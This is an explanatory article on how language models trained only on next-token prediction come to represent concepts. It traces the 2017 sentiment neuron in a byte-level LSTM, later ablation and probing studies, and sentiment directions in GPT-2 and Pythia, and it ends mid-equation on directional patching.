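# How predicting the next token gives language models internal concepts: from the sentiment neuron to features

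## Next-token prediction and what a network stores inside

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are pieces of text, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single bytes. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and a plain English letter or a space takes up one. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which compute these probabilities through long chains of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, come from training rather than from a programmer.

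Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token in existing text. Nobody tells the network what a complaint, a city or a board game is, but researchers keep finding numbers inside these networks that track such things. In a well-known early case, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict Amazon reviews one byte at a time and came across a single number in it that tracked whether the review was positive or negative. Such findings are easy to overstate, mostly because "the network represents sentiment" can mean several different things.

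### The prediction loss

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates a language model with the words "So long and thanks for". The example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Training only requires a text with a known continuation and a check of how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so the model doesn't need to generate any text.

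If that probability was p, the model pays −log₂ p bits. A certain and correct prediction costs nothing, a probability of one half costs 1 bit, a quarter costs 2 bits, and every further halving adds another bit. The loss is the average over a text of T tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The text "the cat sat" can be split into three tokens, "the", " cat" and " sat". If a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4 (made-up numbers), the losses are 1, 3 and 2 bits, which total 6 bits, or 2 bits per token. The product of the three probabilities is 1/64, or 2⁻⁶, which matches the total loss of 6 bits. Krause, Murray and colleagues (2016) explain in *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling* that the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its elements, each given the ones before. Lowering the loss on a text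 is therefore the same as raising the probability of the whole text.

"The cat sat" is 11 bytes long, including spaces, so the model in the example scores 6/11, or about 0.55 bits per byte. Dividing by bytes makes it possible to compare models that split text differently, since a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder guesses. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large collection of training text, prefers bits per byte for this reason. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, uses about 0.29 tokens per byte on that collection, so a loss of 3.4 bits per GPT-2 token is roughly 1 bit per byte.

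A model that gave equal probability to all 256 possible bytes would score 8 bits per byte. Radford and colleagues' review model scored 1.12, which means it gave the correct next byte a probability of about 0.46 on average (geometric mean).

The loss varies a good deal around this average, though. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines the loss of such models byte by byte. Many bytes had almost no loss, and the large losses occurred near the boundaries of short chunks into which the model had in effect grouped the text. One would expect this, because there is little left to guess after "enormou", while many continuations are possible at the start of a new word.

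After each batch of text, the training procedure calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. People call this kind of training unsupervised, because nobody labels the data, or self-supervised, because the text supplies its own targets. Radford and colleagues use the first term and the Stanford slides *Transformers and Large Language Models* use the second, but they mean the same thing here. An ordinary sentiment classifier needs a person to mark each review as positive or negative, whereas a language model gets three prediction exercises, with answers, from the unlabeled text "the cat sat".

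The first and longest stage of training a language model is called pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Later training that shapes the model into an assistant is called post-training. Predicting the next token can require many kinds of knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin point out that filling the gap in "The square root of 4 is …" takes some arithmetic, and "The room wasn't just big it was …" takes a sense of which adjectives are stronger than others.

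### Where the numbers are: LSTMs and transformers

Once training ends, the weights are the same for every input. Any information about this review must therefore be in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between the input and the prediction. A network's architecture determines which activations it has, and two architectures matter here.

The sentiment model of 2017 was a variant of the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. An LSTM goes through a text one token at a time and carries everything it keeps of the past in two lists of numbers, a hidden state h and a set of memory cells c. At each step it combines the new token with the old hidden state. Out of this come a candidate value ĥ for every cell and three "gates", which are numbers between 0 and 1. Without the step numbers, the update that Krause and colleagues give is

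$$c_{\text{new}} = f \odot c_{\text{old}} + i \odot \tanh(\hat h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = o \odot \tanh(c_{\text{new}})$$

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry and tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The forget gate f sets how much of a cell's old value survives, the input gate i how much of the new candidate goes in, and the output gate o how much of the cell reaches the rest of the network at this step. Say a cell holds 0.9, its forget gate is 0.95, its input gate 0.1 and its squashed candidate −0.5. The new value is 0.855 − 0.05 = 0.805. With a forget gate close to 1 and an input gate close to 0, a cell can hold its value almost unchanged over a long stretch of text, which is just what a slow-moving property like the tone of a review would require.

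In the "multiplicative" variant that Radford and colleagues trained, the incoming byte also changes how the network transforms its old hidden state. Their model had 4,096 memory cells, which are its neurons, or units. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, had already found readable LSTM cells that tracked line length, quotation marks and brackets.

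Most language models today are transformers. A transformer has no single running memory. It keeps a separate vector for each token of the text, the residual stream at that token, and builds it up layer by layer. The vector starts out as an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token itself, and each layer then adds two contributions. Leaving out some rescaling steps, they are

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

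The attention part moves information between tokens. For each token it computes a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones, forms a weighted mix of what the streams there contain, and adds the result to the current stream. The MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each token by itself:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here σ is a function that acts on each number separately; in the original design it replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

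Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself and is just the sum of the embedding and all the layer outputs so far. They also note that a model with no layers can use only the current token, so the best it can do is reproduce statistics such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack". Any prediction that depends on earlier tokens needs attention to bring in their information.

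The neurons of a transformer are the hidden units of its MLP layers, the entries of σ(W₁h + b₁). A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the matrices around it to match would leave the model's outputs exactly the same, so there is no particular reason for any single entry of the stream to mean anything. In the MLP layer, σ acts on each unit separately, so rotating the hidden units would change the result. This makes a single neuron more likely to have a meaning but does not guarantee it. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that have nothing obvious in common, possibly because the network stores more features than it has dimensions (the superposition hypothesis).

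In the residual stream, researchers look for directions instead of neurons. A direction is a fixed vector, and the projection of an activation onto it measures how strongly some property is present. For example, suppose the stream has only two dimensions, the activation is (2, 1), and the sentiment direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. An activation of (2.8, 0.4) has the same projection, so the sentiment is the same, although someone looking at only one entry would think it had changed.

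### Readable, compact, used

Someone who says that a model represents sentiment may mean that sentiment can be read from its activations. They may instead mean that the model stores sentiment in one place, such as a single neuron, rather than spreading it over thousands, or that the model's own predictions depend on it. Each claim requires a different test.

Researchers test whether a property is readable from a model's activations with a probe, a term that *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces to Alain and Bengio in 2017. A researcher runs labeled texts through the finished language model, records the activations h at some layer, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from those activations. The classifier is usually linear, meaning it computes Wh + b and turns the result into a probability. If it does well on texts outside its own training set, the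 property is readable at that layer. The language model itself never trains on the labels.

A probe can score well by memorizing which words go with which label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out. The usual safeguard is a control task, in which researchers give every word a random label, train the same kind of probe on those labels, and check how far the real score exceeds the control score. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also advise keeping probes simple, since a powerful one may compute the property itself from other information. A low score doesn't prove the property is absent, because the network may store it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Probes can also find only the properties researchers think to look for, a limitation that *Probing Classifiers* (2021)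 describes as inherent to the method.

A probe that uses all the activations at once cannot show whether a property is stored in just a few neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) therefore limited its probes to at most k neurons, so that setting k = 1 tests whether a single neuron is enough. It covered over 100 properties in seven models of the open Pythia family. In early layers, many properties needed a combination of several polysemantic neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed to represent a single property, such as whether the text is Python code. A rougher test compares a threshold on one unit with a classifier that uses every unit. In the 2017 model, the single sentiment cell classified film reviews almost as well as all 4,096 cells together.

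It is hard to tell from such tests which property one has found. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of looking for a neuron that represents politicians. If the test data contain only names of politicians and other people, a neuron that responds to politics in general will look like a politician neuron. If the data contain politicians' names and random words, so will a neuron that responds to any person. The neuron's errors give some hint. A neuron that fires on every politician but also on much else is either polysemantic or tracks something broader, while one that fires only on politicians but misses many of them may track something narrower. How compact a representation is also depends on whether one counts directions or entries. In the two-dimensional example above, sentiment takes up a single direction but involves both entries.

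Neither test shows that the model uses the property. A probe is a second classifier that the researcher trains and attaches to the model, so its success only means that the information is available to the probe. The model's later layers may never use that information, or the probe may have picked up something correlated with the property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested networks for a property that was pure noise with respect to the task they had learned, and probes still recovered it well above chance.

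To find out about use, one has to intervene: change the activation while the model runs and see what happens to the output. Ablation removes something. For a neuron this usually means setting it to zero or to its average value, and for a direction w it means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^{\top} w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w$$

In the example, removing the sentiment component from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection onto the sentiment direction is zero. Steering sets the projection to a chosen value or adds to it. Adding three times the direction to (2, 1) gives (3.8, 3.4), with a projection of 5. If the model then writes more cheerful text, some later part of the network responds to that direction. Radford and colleagues steered their model by holding its sentiment cell at a fixed value while it wrote reviews.

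Interventions of this kind have repeatedly shown that a probe can read information that the model makes little use of. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took an existing probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the model's activations into a large set of learned features. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of the outputs. Ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features. How much a model uses what a probe can read also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studied how models represent the broader category a word belongs to. Linear classifiers could read this relation in all four models, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions only weakly affected its predictions.

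A model can also use information that a probe can barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects, and swapped activations between images to see which ones affected the answer. Swapping some middle-layer activations changed the model's count, even though probes could read almost no count information from them. Probes could read the count from some final-layer activations, but swapping those had no effect on the answer.

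If ablation changes a model's output, whatever was removed probably mattered. A clumsy removal can also damage neighbouring information, though, so it is worth comparing the result with the effect of removing random directions or features of the same size. If the output stays the same, little can be concluded, because the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer by another route. Barez and colleagues explicitly warn against treating an unchanged output as proof that the information goes unused.

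## The sentiment neuron of 2017

OpenAI published its review-predicting network, which contained the sentiment cell, in April 2017. Radford and colleagues wanted a representation of sentiment learned without labels, and they picked their training text accordingly. An earlier method, skip-thought vectors, had trained an encoder on books to predict neighbouring sentences, and its output did worse on sentiment tests than networks trained with labels. Radford and colleagues suspected that books were the wrong training text and that the models were too small. They were surprised that sentiment ended up in a single cell. *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the post that announced the result, reports that they had not expected an interpretable feature at all.

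### A month of Amazon reviews

The training text was 82 million product reviews from 1996 to 2014, about 38 billion bytes after removing duplicates. The researchers split it into 1,000 equal parts, set aside one for validation and one for testing, and trained on the rest once. Each training step used 128 stretches of 256 bytes. The network kept its memory from one stretch to the next, so it could carry information across more than 256 bytes. Training took about a million weight updates over a month on four graphics processors, and the network reached the 1.12 bits per byte mentioned earlier.

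They had tried several architectures at small scale and kept the one that predicted best, so sentiment played no part in the choice. The winner was a single-layer multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units, a design that goes back to the thesis *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (2015). An ordinary LSTM multiplies the old hidden state by a matrix, multiplies the new input by another, and adds the two results. The matrix for the old state is the same whichever byte has just arrived. The multiplicative version adds a step before this:

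$$m = (W_{mx}\,x) \odot (W_{mh}\,h_{\text{old}})$$

Here x stands for the current byte, so W_mx x is a list of 4,096 scaling factors, and every possible byte has its own list. The vector m then replaces the old hidden state in the rest of the update:

$$\hat h = W_{hx}x + W_{hm}m, \qquad i = \sigma(W_{ix}x + W_{im}m)$$

The forget and output gates have the same form as the input gate i. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only two units and W_mh h_old is (0.5, −0.2). If the factors for an exclamation mark are (2, 0) and those for the letter t are (−1, 3), then m is (1, 0) after the exclamation mark and (−0.5, −0.6) after the t. The byte determines which parts of the same memory are passed on and with what sign.

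This in effect gives each possible byte its own transition matrix, W_hm diag(W_mx x) W_mh. Storing 256 separate matrices of that size would take about 4.3 billion weights. The factored form needs only five recurrent matrices, one more than an ordinary LSTM, with about 84 million weights in total.

Krause and colleagues argued that a multiplicative network should recover faster from surprises, because a new byte can change the state a lot without erasing what was there. They compared it with a stacked LSTM on Wikipedia text. Their losses on the most surprising characters were nearly the same, at 6.27 and 6.29 bits. On the next character, the multiplicative network's loss was 2.26 bits and the stacked LSTM's was 2.48, a gap about twice the average. These results are unrelated to sentiment, and later reproductions found sentiment units in ordinary LSTMs too.

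### How a penalty led to one unit

To turn the trained network into a sentiment classifier, the researchers fed it a text, took the final values of all 4,096 cells and squashed them with tanh into the range from −1 to 1. On this list of numbers z they trained a logistic regression, which computes the probability of a positive label as σ(w·z + b). The weights w came from labeled examples, by minimizing

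$$-\sum_{n}\log p(y_n \mid z_n) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{4096} |w_j|$$

where y_n is the correct label of example n. The second term is called an L1 penalty. It charges the same rate λ for every bit of weight, however small the weight is, so a weight moves away from zero only if its unit improves the fit by more than that rate. Most units don't, and their weights stay at exactly zero. The more common L2 penalty uses squares, which cost next to nothing close to zero, and so it leaves a little weight on everything.

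Radford and colleagues had chosen L1 because it worked better when they had very few labels. This hinted that most of the units were irrelevant to sentiment, since L1 is known to help in such cases. According to OpenAI, the classifier used surprisingly few units, and one stood out when the researchers compared their contributions. In an early version of *sentiment discovery*, the chip company Nvidia's code for reproducing the experiment, the classifier kept 107 of 4,096 units.

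With all units available, the classifier scored 91.8% on the binary Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews that people had labeled as positive or negative. The previous best was 90.2%, from an ensemble of 30 models. The classifier matched a convolutional network after training on 11 labeled sentences, and matched the ensemble after training on 232. Both of those systems had trained on all 6,920 labeled sentences. On the finer-grained version of the same test, the classifier scored 52.9%, below the earlier best of 53.6%, a result Radford and colleagues call confusing.

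The main evidence that a single unit tracks sentiment comes from IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews. After the network had processed a review, the final value of the sentiment cell fell into one of two well-separated clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this value classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a logistic regression on all 4,096 units. The single unit also did better than a strong supervised method based on word sequences (91.87%), but worse than the best system of the time (94.09%).

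OpenAI's post also tracked the cell's value character by character. Words like "best" and "horrendous" changed it sharply. In a sentence complaining that 99.8 percent of something "got lost in the film", the value dropped after "lost" and again at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" has no sentiment of its own. This single example suggests that the cell does more than add up positive and negative words.

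### Writing reviews with the unit held fixed

These results show that sentiment can be read from the unit. To test whether the unit also affects the network's output, Radford and colleagues fixed its value at +1 or −1 for every byte while the network generated reviews. At +1, the network wrote lines like "Best hammock ever!" and recommended some well-fitting pants, while at −1 it wrote about a blank package and called it "a waste of time and money".

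The negative samples were more mixed in sentiment. One opens with "Great little item" before a complaint about how hard it is to attach to a crib, and another has "great product" at the start and "Broken product" two sentences later. Radford and colleagues suggest that this reflects the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. Another cause may be that they fixed only one cell, so the other 4,095 could still respond to cheerful words the network had already produced.

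This is a weak measurement, because the paper prints only ten samples, five for each setting, and doesn't score them or compare them with samples generated while another unit is held fixed. Values of exactly +1 and −1 are also slightly outside the network's normal range, because tanh only approaches those limits. Still, the samples differ clearly and in the expected way. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) also used this overwriting method, building on Nvidia's code, to control the sentiment of machine-written fake reviews. So the later steps of the network do respond to this cell.

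### Limits and guesses in the original paper

The representation worked best on text that resembled its training data. On a set of 598,000 Yelp reviews, accuracy leveled off after about ten labeled examples and rose only a little over one point with ten thousand times as many. With the full dataset it reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier based only on which short word sequences occur. Radford and colleagues offer several explanations. Yelp reviews discuss the hospitality and location of businesses, which the product reviews used for training hardly mention. A byte-level network may also retain mostly the last few sentences of a long document. Finally, a linear classifier on fixed features eventually stops improving, while a model that trains all its weights on the task can continue.

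The network did worse on text other than reviews. In the SICK test, a system rates how closely two sentences are related in meaning. The sentences come from descriptions of images and videos, such as one about a sea turtle hunting for fish. The network's scores had a correlation of 0.792 with human judgments, compared with 0.858 for the skip-thought vectors and 0.868 for a supervised system. The skip-thought encoder, which was trained on books, had done worse than the network on sentiment. What a model represents depends heavily on what it was trained to predict, which for this network was product reviews.

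*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* leaves open why the network stored sentiment in a single cell. One guess is that knowing the sentiment helps a great deal in predicting a review. That would explain why the network represents sentiment, but not why it uses only one cell. For this, the paper points to the LSTM's gates, which act on each cell separately, so a single cell can store a lasting property as long as its forget gate stays open. If sentiment were spread across fifty cells, all fifty would have to maintain their values together. The paper also describes the cell as a scaled-up relative of the quotation and line-position cells that Karpathy and colleagues had found. OpenAI's post went further and proposed that large networks trained to predict the next step of their input generally behave this way, though results from a single network couldn't settle whether they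 do.

### What happens when the neuron is deleted

The IMDB figures show that the model's other 4,095 units add little once the sentiment neuron is available. This could be because those units hold little sentiment information, or because they hold the same information as the sentiment neuron. The figures therefore don't establish Radford and colleagues' conclusion that almost all the sentiment information in the model sits in this one neuron.

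Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by removing the neuron. Using OpenAI's published weights, they trained logistic regressions on the final cell values of all units, of all units except the sentiment neuron, and of the sentiment neuron alone. They did this for four sets of reviews: SST, IMDB, and two sets of short texts, MR (sentences from film reviews) and CR (customer reviews of products). They split the data into training and test sets themselves, so their figures differ a little from OpenAI's. Accuracy in percent was as follows.

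| Inputs to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment neuron deleted | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the neuron lowers accuracy by about half a point on three of the datasets. On SST, accuracy rises by 0.11 points, which is two sentences on a test set of about the standard size (1,821 sentences). That difference is too small to support Donnelly and Roegiest's statement that the neuron even appears to hurt the classifier on SST. They also deleted every other unit in turn and found one whose removal raised accuracy to 92.15%, but with 4,096 deletions to choose from, some unit will look harmful by chance.

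Relying on the neuron alone hurts accuracy more on SST, shown in the bottom row, than on IMDB. On SST, the error rate rises from 8.2% with all units to 11.5% with the neuron alone, an increase of about 40%. On IMDB, it rises by only about 10%. A long review gives the neuron many cues about sentiment, whereas a single sentence may contain just one.

Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 100 units at random, trained a classifier on them, and repeated this 1,000 times. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment neuron, whose score fell in the lower tail of the distribution. A random set of 100 has only a 2.4% chance of including the sentiment neuron, so nearly all of the classifiers did not use it. A typical unit may still carry little information about sentiment, since each classifier had 100 inputs to the neuron's one. But the information is spread in small amounts over much of the network, and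 a classifier can collect it from almost any sample of units. Donnelly and Roegiest also report a few other single units that rival the sentiment neuron.

This refutes the claim that the neuron holds almost all the sentiment information, but it leaves open whether the language model relies on the neuron. The test deletes the unit from the classifier's inputs only after the language model has processed the text, so the sentiment neuron was still working while the network computed the other 4,095 numbers. In the update given above, the vector m mixes the entire old hidden state, including the sentiment neuron's entry, and feeds the result to every cell and gate at the next byte. The other cells may therefore carry sentiment information because they received it from the neuron, or they may have computed it independently, and the deletion test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

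*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of ablation. It sets units to zero in a trained classifier to see which ones matter for a given property, and separately sets units to zero inside the language model to see how much worse its predictions get. For the sentiment neuron, the second kind would mean holding the cell at zero or at its average while the network reads reviews, and measuring how much the loss rises, particularly on words like "love" or "refund". Neither Radford and colleagues nor Donnelly and Roegiest did this.

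Even that experiment might have been hard to interpret. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) describes a case where zeroing about 400 neurons in one layer of a language model left its output unchanged. Zeroing 80 to 90% of the layer's neurons produced errors, but these were mostly nonsensical punctuation. Shifting the values of far fewer neurons changed the output in ways closer to what one would expect. Fixing the sentiment cell at +1 or −1 is this more informative kind of intervention, so the ten generated samples, though few, remain better evidence about whether the model uses the cell than any of the classifier accuracies.

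The sentiment neuron alone is usually enough to tell whether a review is positive, though it isn't necessary for this. Changing its value changes what the model writes. It is unknown how much worse the model's predictions would be without it.

Donnelly and Roegiest also tested what kind of sentiment the final state holds by adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in SST. The accuracy of the classifier on the final state fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, hardly better than guessing. Adding "Terrible" instead lowered it to 72.16%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one extra word made little difference, but adding ten positive words lowered accuracy to 50.30%. A classifier that used each cell's average over the whole text stayed near 89% on SST with either word added.

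This is a serious flaw for practical sentiment analysis, since anyone could fool the system with a single word. It is less damning as evidence about the language model, whose task was to predict the next byte. Just after "Wonderful", the tone of the last few words is a better guide to that byte than the verdict of the whole review. Radford and colleagues had already described the unit as a running estimate of *local* sentiment, and suspected that the final state favours the last few sentences. The test covers the whole state, because the classifier used all 4,096 units, but it suggests that "current tone" describes the property better than "the reviewer's opinion". The two usually agree at the end of a review, where the original experiment took its readings.

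### Other networks with the same unit

In a version of their paper submitted to a 2018 conference, Radford and colleagues reported training a second model that differed only in a technical detail of how it represented its weights. Its best single unit scored 92.42% on IMDB, almost the same as the first model's 92.30%, which suggests that the first result was not a fluke.

Puri, Kirby and colleagues at Nvidia focused mainly on speed in their reproduction, *Large Scale Language Modeling* (2018). They used 128 graphics processors to train the same architecture on the same reviews in about four hours instead of a month. With all units, the model scored 90.1% on SST and 90.4% on IMDB, a little below the original. A larger network with 8,192 units predicted better, at 1.038 bits per character, and reached 93.8% on SST.

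Puri and colleagues trained many copies of the 4,096-unit network while looking for settings that would work at high speed, and some of the runs went badly. The runs that ended near 1.11 bits per character reached around 92% accuracy on IMDB. One that ended at 1.25 bits reached 86%, one at 1.38 reached 75%, and one at 1.48 reached only 67%. All the runs made one pass through the same reviews and differed only in batch size and learning rate. Sentiment became easier to read from the network as prediction improved, although no one had trained it for sentiment. This isn't proof that sentiment in particular drives the loss down, because a badly trained network is presumably worse at everything.

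The early version of *sentiment discovery* also looked at single units. On SST, its best unit, number 1,285, scored 86.71% alone, while all units together scored 91.27%. The gap is larger than on IMDB, in line with what Donnelly and Roegiest found. In OpenAI's network, the sentiment neuron is number 2,388. Both the number and the sign are arbitrary. According to Nvidia's notes, training sometimes yields a unit that is high for positive text and sometimes one that is high for negative text. Donnelly and Roegiest got the opposite sign from OpenAI's when they trained their own copy. Either sign can occur because flipping the sign of a cell and of the weights around it leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

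A smaller study, Denk's bachelor's thesis *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models* (2018), varied the amount of training text. An ordinary LSTM trained on 200,000 reviews developed no sentiment unit. Results improved with 2 million reviews and again with 20 million, when all units together reached about 87% on SST. Denk also looked for units that tracked other properties. A model trained on some 23,000 emails had a unit that separated spam from normal mail fairly well (87% alone, 91% with all units, in one version of the experiment). A model trained on 58,000 song lyrics had no unit for happy or sad songs, but even all its units together reached only 62%, so the model had hardly picked up mood at all. The spam result adds evidence from a different kind of text, since every other reproduction used the same Amazon reviews.

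### From the neuron to the first GPT

OpenAI treated the neuron as a sign that predicting text might be a good way to prepare a network for other tasks, rather than as a finished result about interpretability. It first developed the same design further. In December 2017 it released *Block Sparse GPU Kernels*, software for running networks in which whole blocks of the weight matrices are zero, and used it to train a sparse version of the review model. SiliconANGLE (2017) quotes OpenAI as saying that this cut the best error rate on IMDB from 5.91% to 5.01%, which partly addressed the earlier weakness on long documents.

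In its June 2018 announcement of GPT, OpenAI wrote that it developed the approach "following our sentiment neuron work", which had shown that unsupervised training on enough data can produce surprisingly useful features. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues tested whether one pretrained model could serve many different tasks. They replaced the LSTM with a 12-layer transformer and the Amazon reviews with over 7,000 unpublished books. After pretraining, they added one output layer and fine-tuned the model, which means they continued to train all the weights on labeled examples of each task instead of keeping the network's features fixed. The resulting model beat the best earlier systems on 9 of 12 tasks, including answering questions about school reading passages and choosing the right ending for a story.

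GPT was trained on books instead of reviews, even though the 2017 paper had called it unrealistic to expect a model trained on books to preserve the exact sentiment of a review. The older approach was still ahead on sentiment. GPT scored 91.3% on SST, while the sparse descendant of the sentiment-neuron model scored 93.2%, the best result in the GPT paper's comparison. But GPT had not been trained on 82 million reviews, and fine-tuning made up for most of the difference. The same transformer scored 84.0% without pretraining, while an LSTM with pretraining scored 90.5%, so pretraining mattered much more than the new architecture on this task. The transformer had a clearer advantage on most of the other tasks, though the LSTM did slightly better on one, recognizing paraphrases.

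Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues also found a way to read sentiment from GPT without training a classifier. They appended the word "very" to a review sentence and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. This was right about 80% of the time on SST. It tests whether the model uses sentiment more directly than a probe does, because the answer comes from the model's own prediction, which has to depend on the sentence's tone. Across several tasks, the accuracy of similar methods rose steadily over pretraining. Radford and colleagues hypothesized that a language model learns to do many of these tasks because doing them helps it predict text, which extends the 2017 guess about sentiment to a much wider range of tasks.

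The GPT paper did not look for a sentiment neuron. The 2017 explanation for why sentiment sat in one unit depended on memory cells that each have their own forget gate. Transformers have no such cells, so the explanation gives no reason to expect a sentiment neuron in them. In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) searched transformers for a sentiment direction rather than a single unit.

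## Sentiment as a direction in GPT-2 and Pythia

Tigges and colleagues found that GPT-2 and the Pythia models have a sentiment direction in their residual streams. Projecting onto this direction separates positive from negative text, and changing the projection changed the models' answers. The direction combines many entries of the residual stream, whereas the 2017 LSTM represented sentiment in a single cell.

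### From word arithmetic to directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent high-level properties as directions in activation space. It goes back to a 2013 paper by Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, who examined the word vectors inside a recurrent network trained to predict the next word, without any gender labels. They took the vector for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and got a vector close to the one for "queen". This works if the step from "man" to "woman" is nearly the same vector as the step from "king" to "queen", so that one direction represents gender across different pairs of words.

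A word vector is the same in every text, while a transformer computes new activations for each text. In 2023, Park, Choe and Veitch formalized the linear representation hypothesis for language models. They take pairs of output words that differ in only one concept, such as "king" and "queen", and call the concept linear if the difference between the two words' vectors points the same way in every pair. They then show that a linear probe can read such a concept from an activation, and that adding a suitable vector to the activation makes the concept more likely in the output without disturbing unrelated concepts. The hypothesis doesn't hold for everything, since models represent some quantities along curves.

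A neuron is a direction with a single non-zero entry, so the sentiment cell already fits the hypothesis. Nothing in a residual stream favors directions that line up with a single entry, but an LSTM's separate gates may. Suppose two cells have forget gates of 1 and 0.5 and nothing new comes in. A property stored in the first cell alone, as (1, 0), is still (1, 0) at the next step, but one stored across both, as (0.6, 0.8), becomes (0.6, 0.4), which is weaker and points in a different direction. It would keep its direction only if both gates had the same value.

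### Five ways of finding the direction

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the study, begins with a toy review: "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb are both positive ("incredible", "enjoyed") or both negative ("horrible", "hated"), and the model should continue with a word like "great" or "terrible". The template uses 85 adjectives and 8 verbs and is simple enough for the smallest models to complete without further training.

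The researchers recorded the residual stream at the adjective and looked for a direction that separates the positive reviews P from the negative reviews N. The simplest method takes the average activation of each group and subtracts one from the other:

$$d = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} a_x \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} a_x$$

Here a_x is the activation at the adjective of review x. Another method trains a linear probe (a logistic regression) and uses its weights as the direction. Two methods ignore the labels. K-means clustering sorts the activations into two groups and takes the line between their centers, and principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the activations vary most. The last method, distributed alignment search (DAS), adjusts a direction by gradient descent to maximize how much swapping the projections of a positive and a negative review along it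 changes the model's prediction of the next word.

In GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between any two of the five directions was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A random direction had a similarity of at most 0.024 with any of them. The highest similarity, between the mean difference and the probe, is partly expected, because with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the first training step of a probe that starts from zero weights is exactly along the mean difference.

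Tigges and colleagues conclude that the five methods give noisy estimates of a single direction. This fits the results for GPT-2 small and Pythia-2.8b well, but the directions are less similar in other models in the 2024 version of the paper. In StableLM-3B, the k-means and DAS directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.30, or an angle of about 73 degrees.

The direction also works outside the template. The researchers projected words from ordinary web text onto it in GPT-2 small and had GPT-4 label the words with the most extreme values. The sign of the projection matched GPT-4's label for 78% to 89% of these words, depending on the method used to find the direction. Most words in the middle of the range were neutral. In Pythia-1.4b, a direction fitted to English adjectives gave values that looked sensible on the opening of *Harry Potter* in French, but the researchers only checked them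 by eye.

### Swapping one number between two reviews

To test whether a model uses the direction, the researchers ran it on two texts of the same length and opposite sentiment. In ordinary activation patching, one copies an activation from the first run into the second and sees whether the output moves toward the first answer. Directional patching copies only the projection onto one direction d of length one:

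$$\tilde h = h_{\text{second}} - (h_{\text{second}}\cdot d)\,d + (h_{\text{first}}\cdot d)\,d$$

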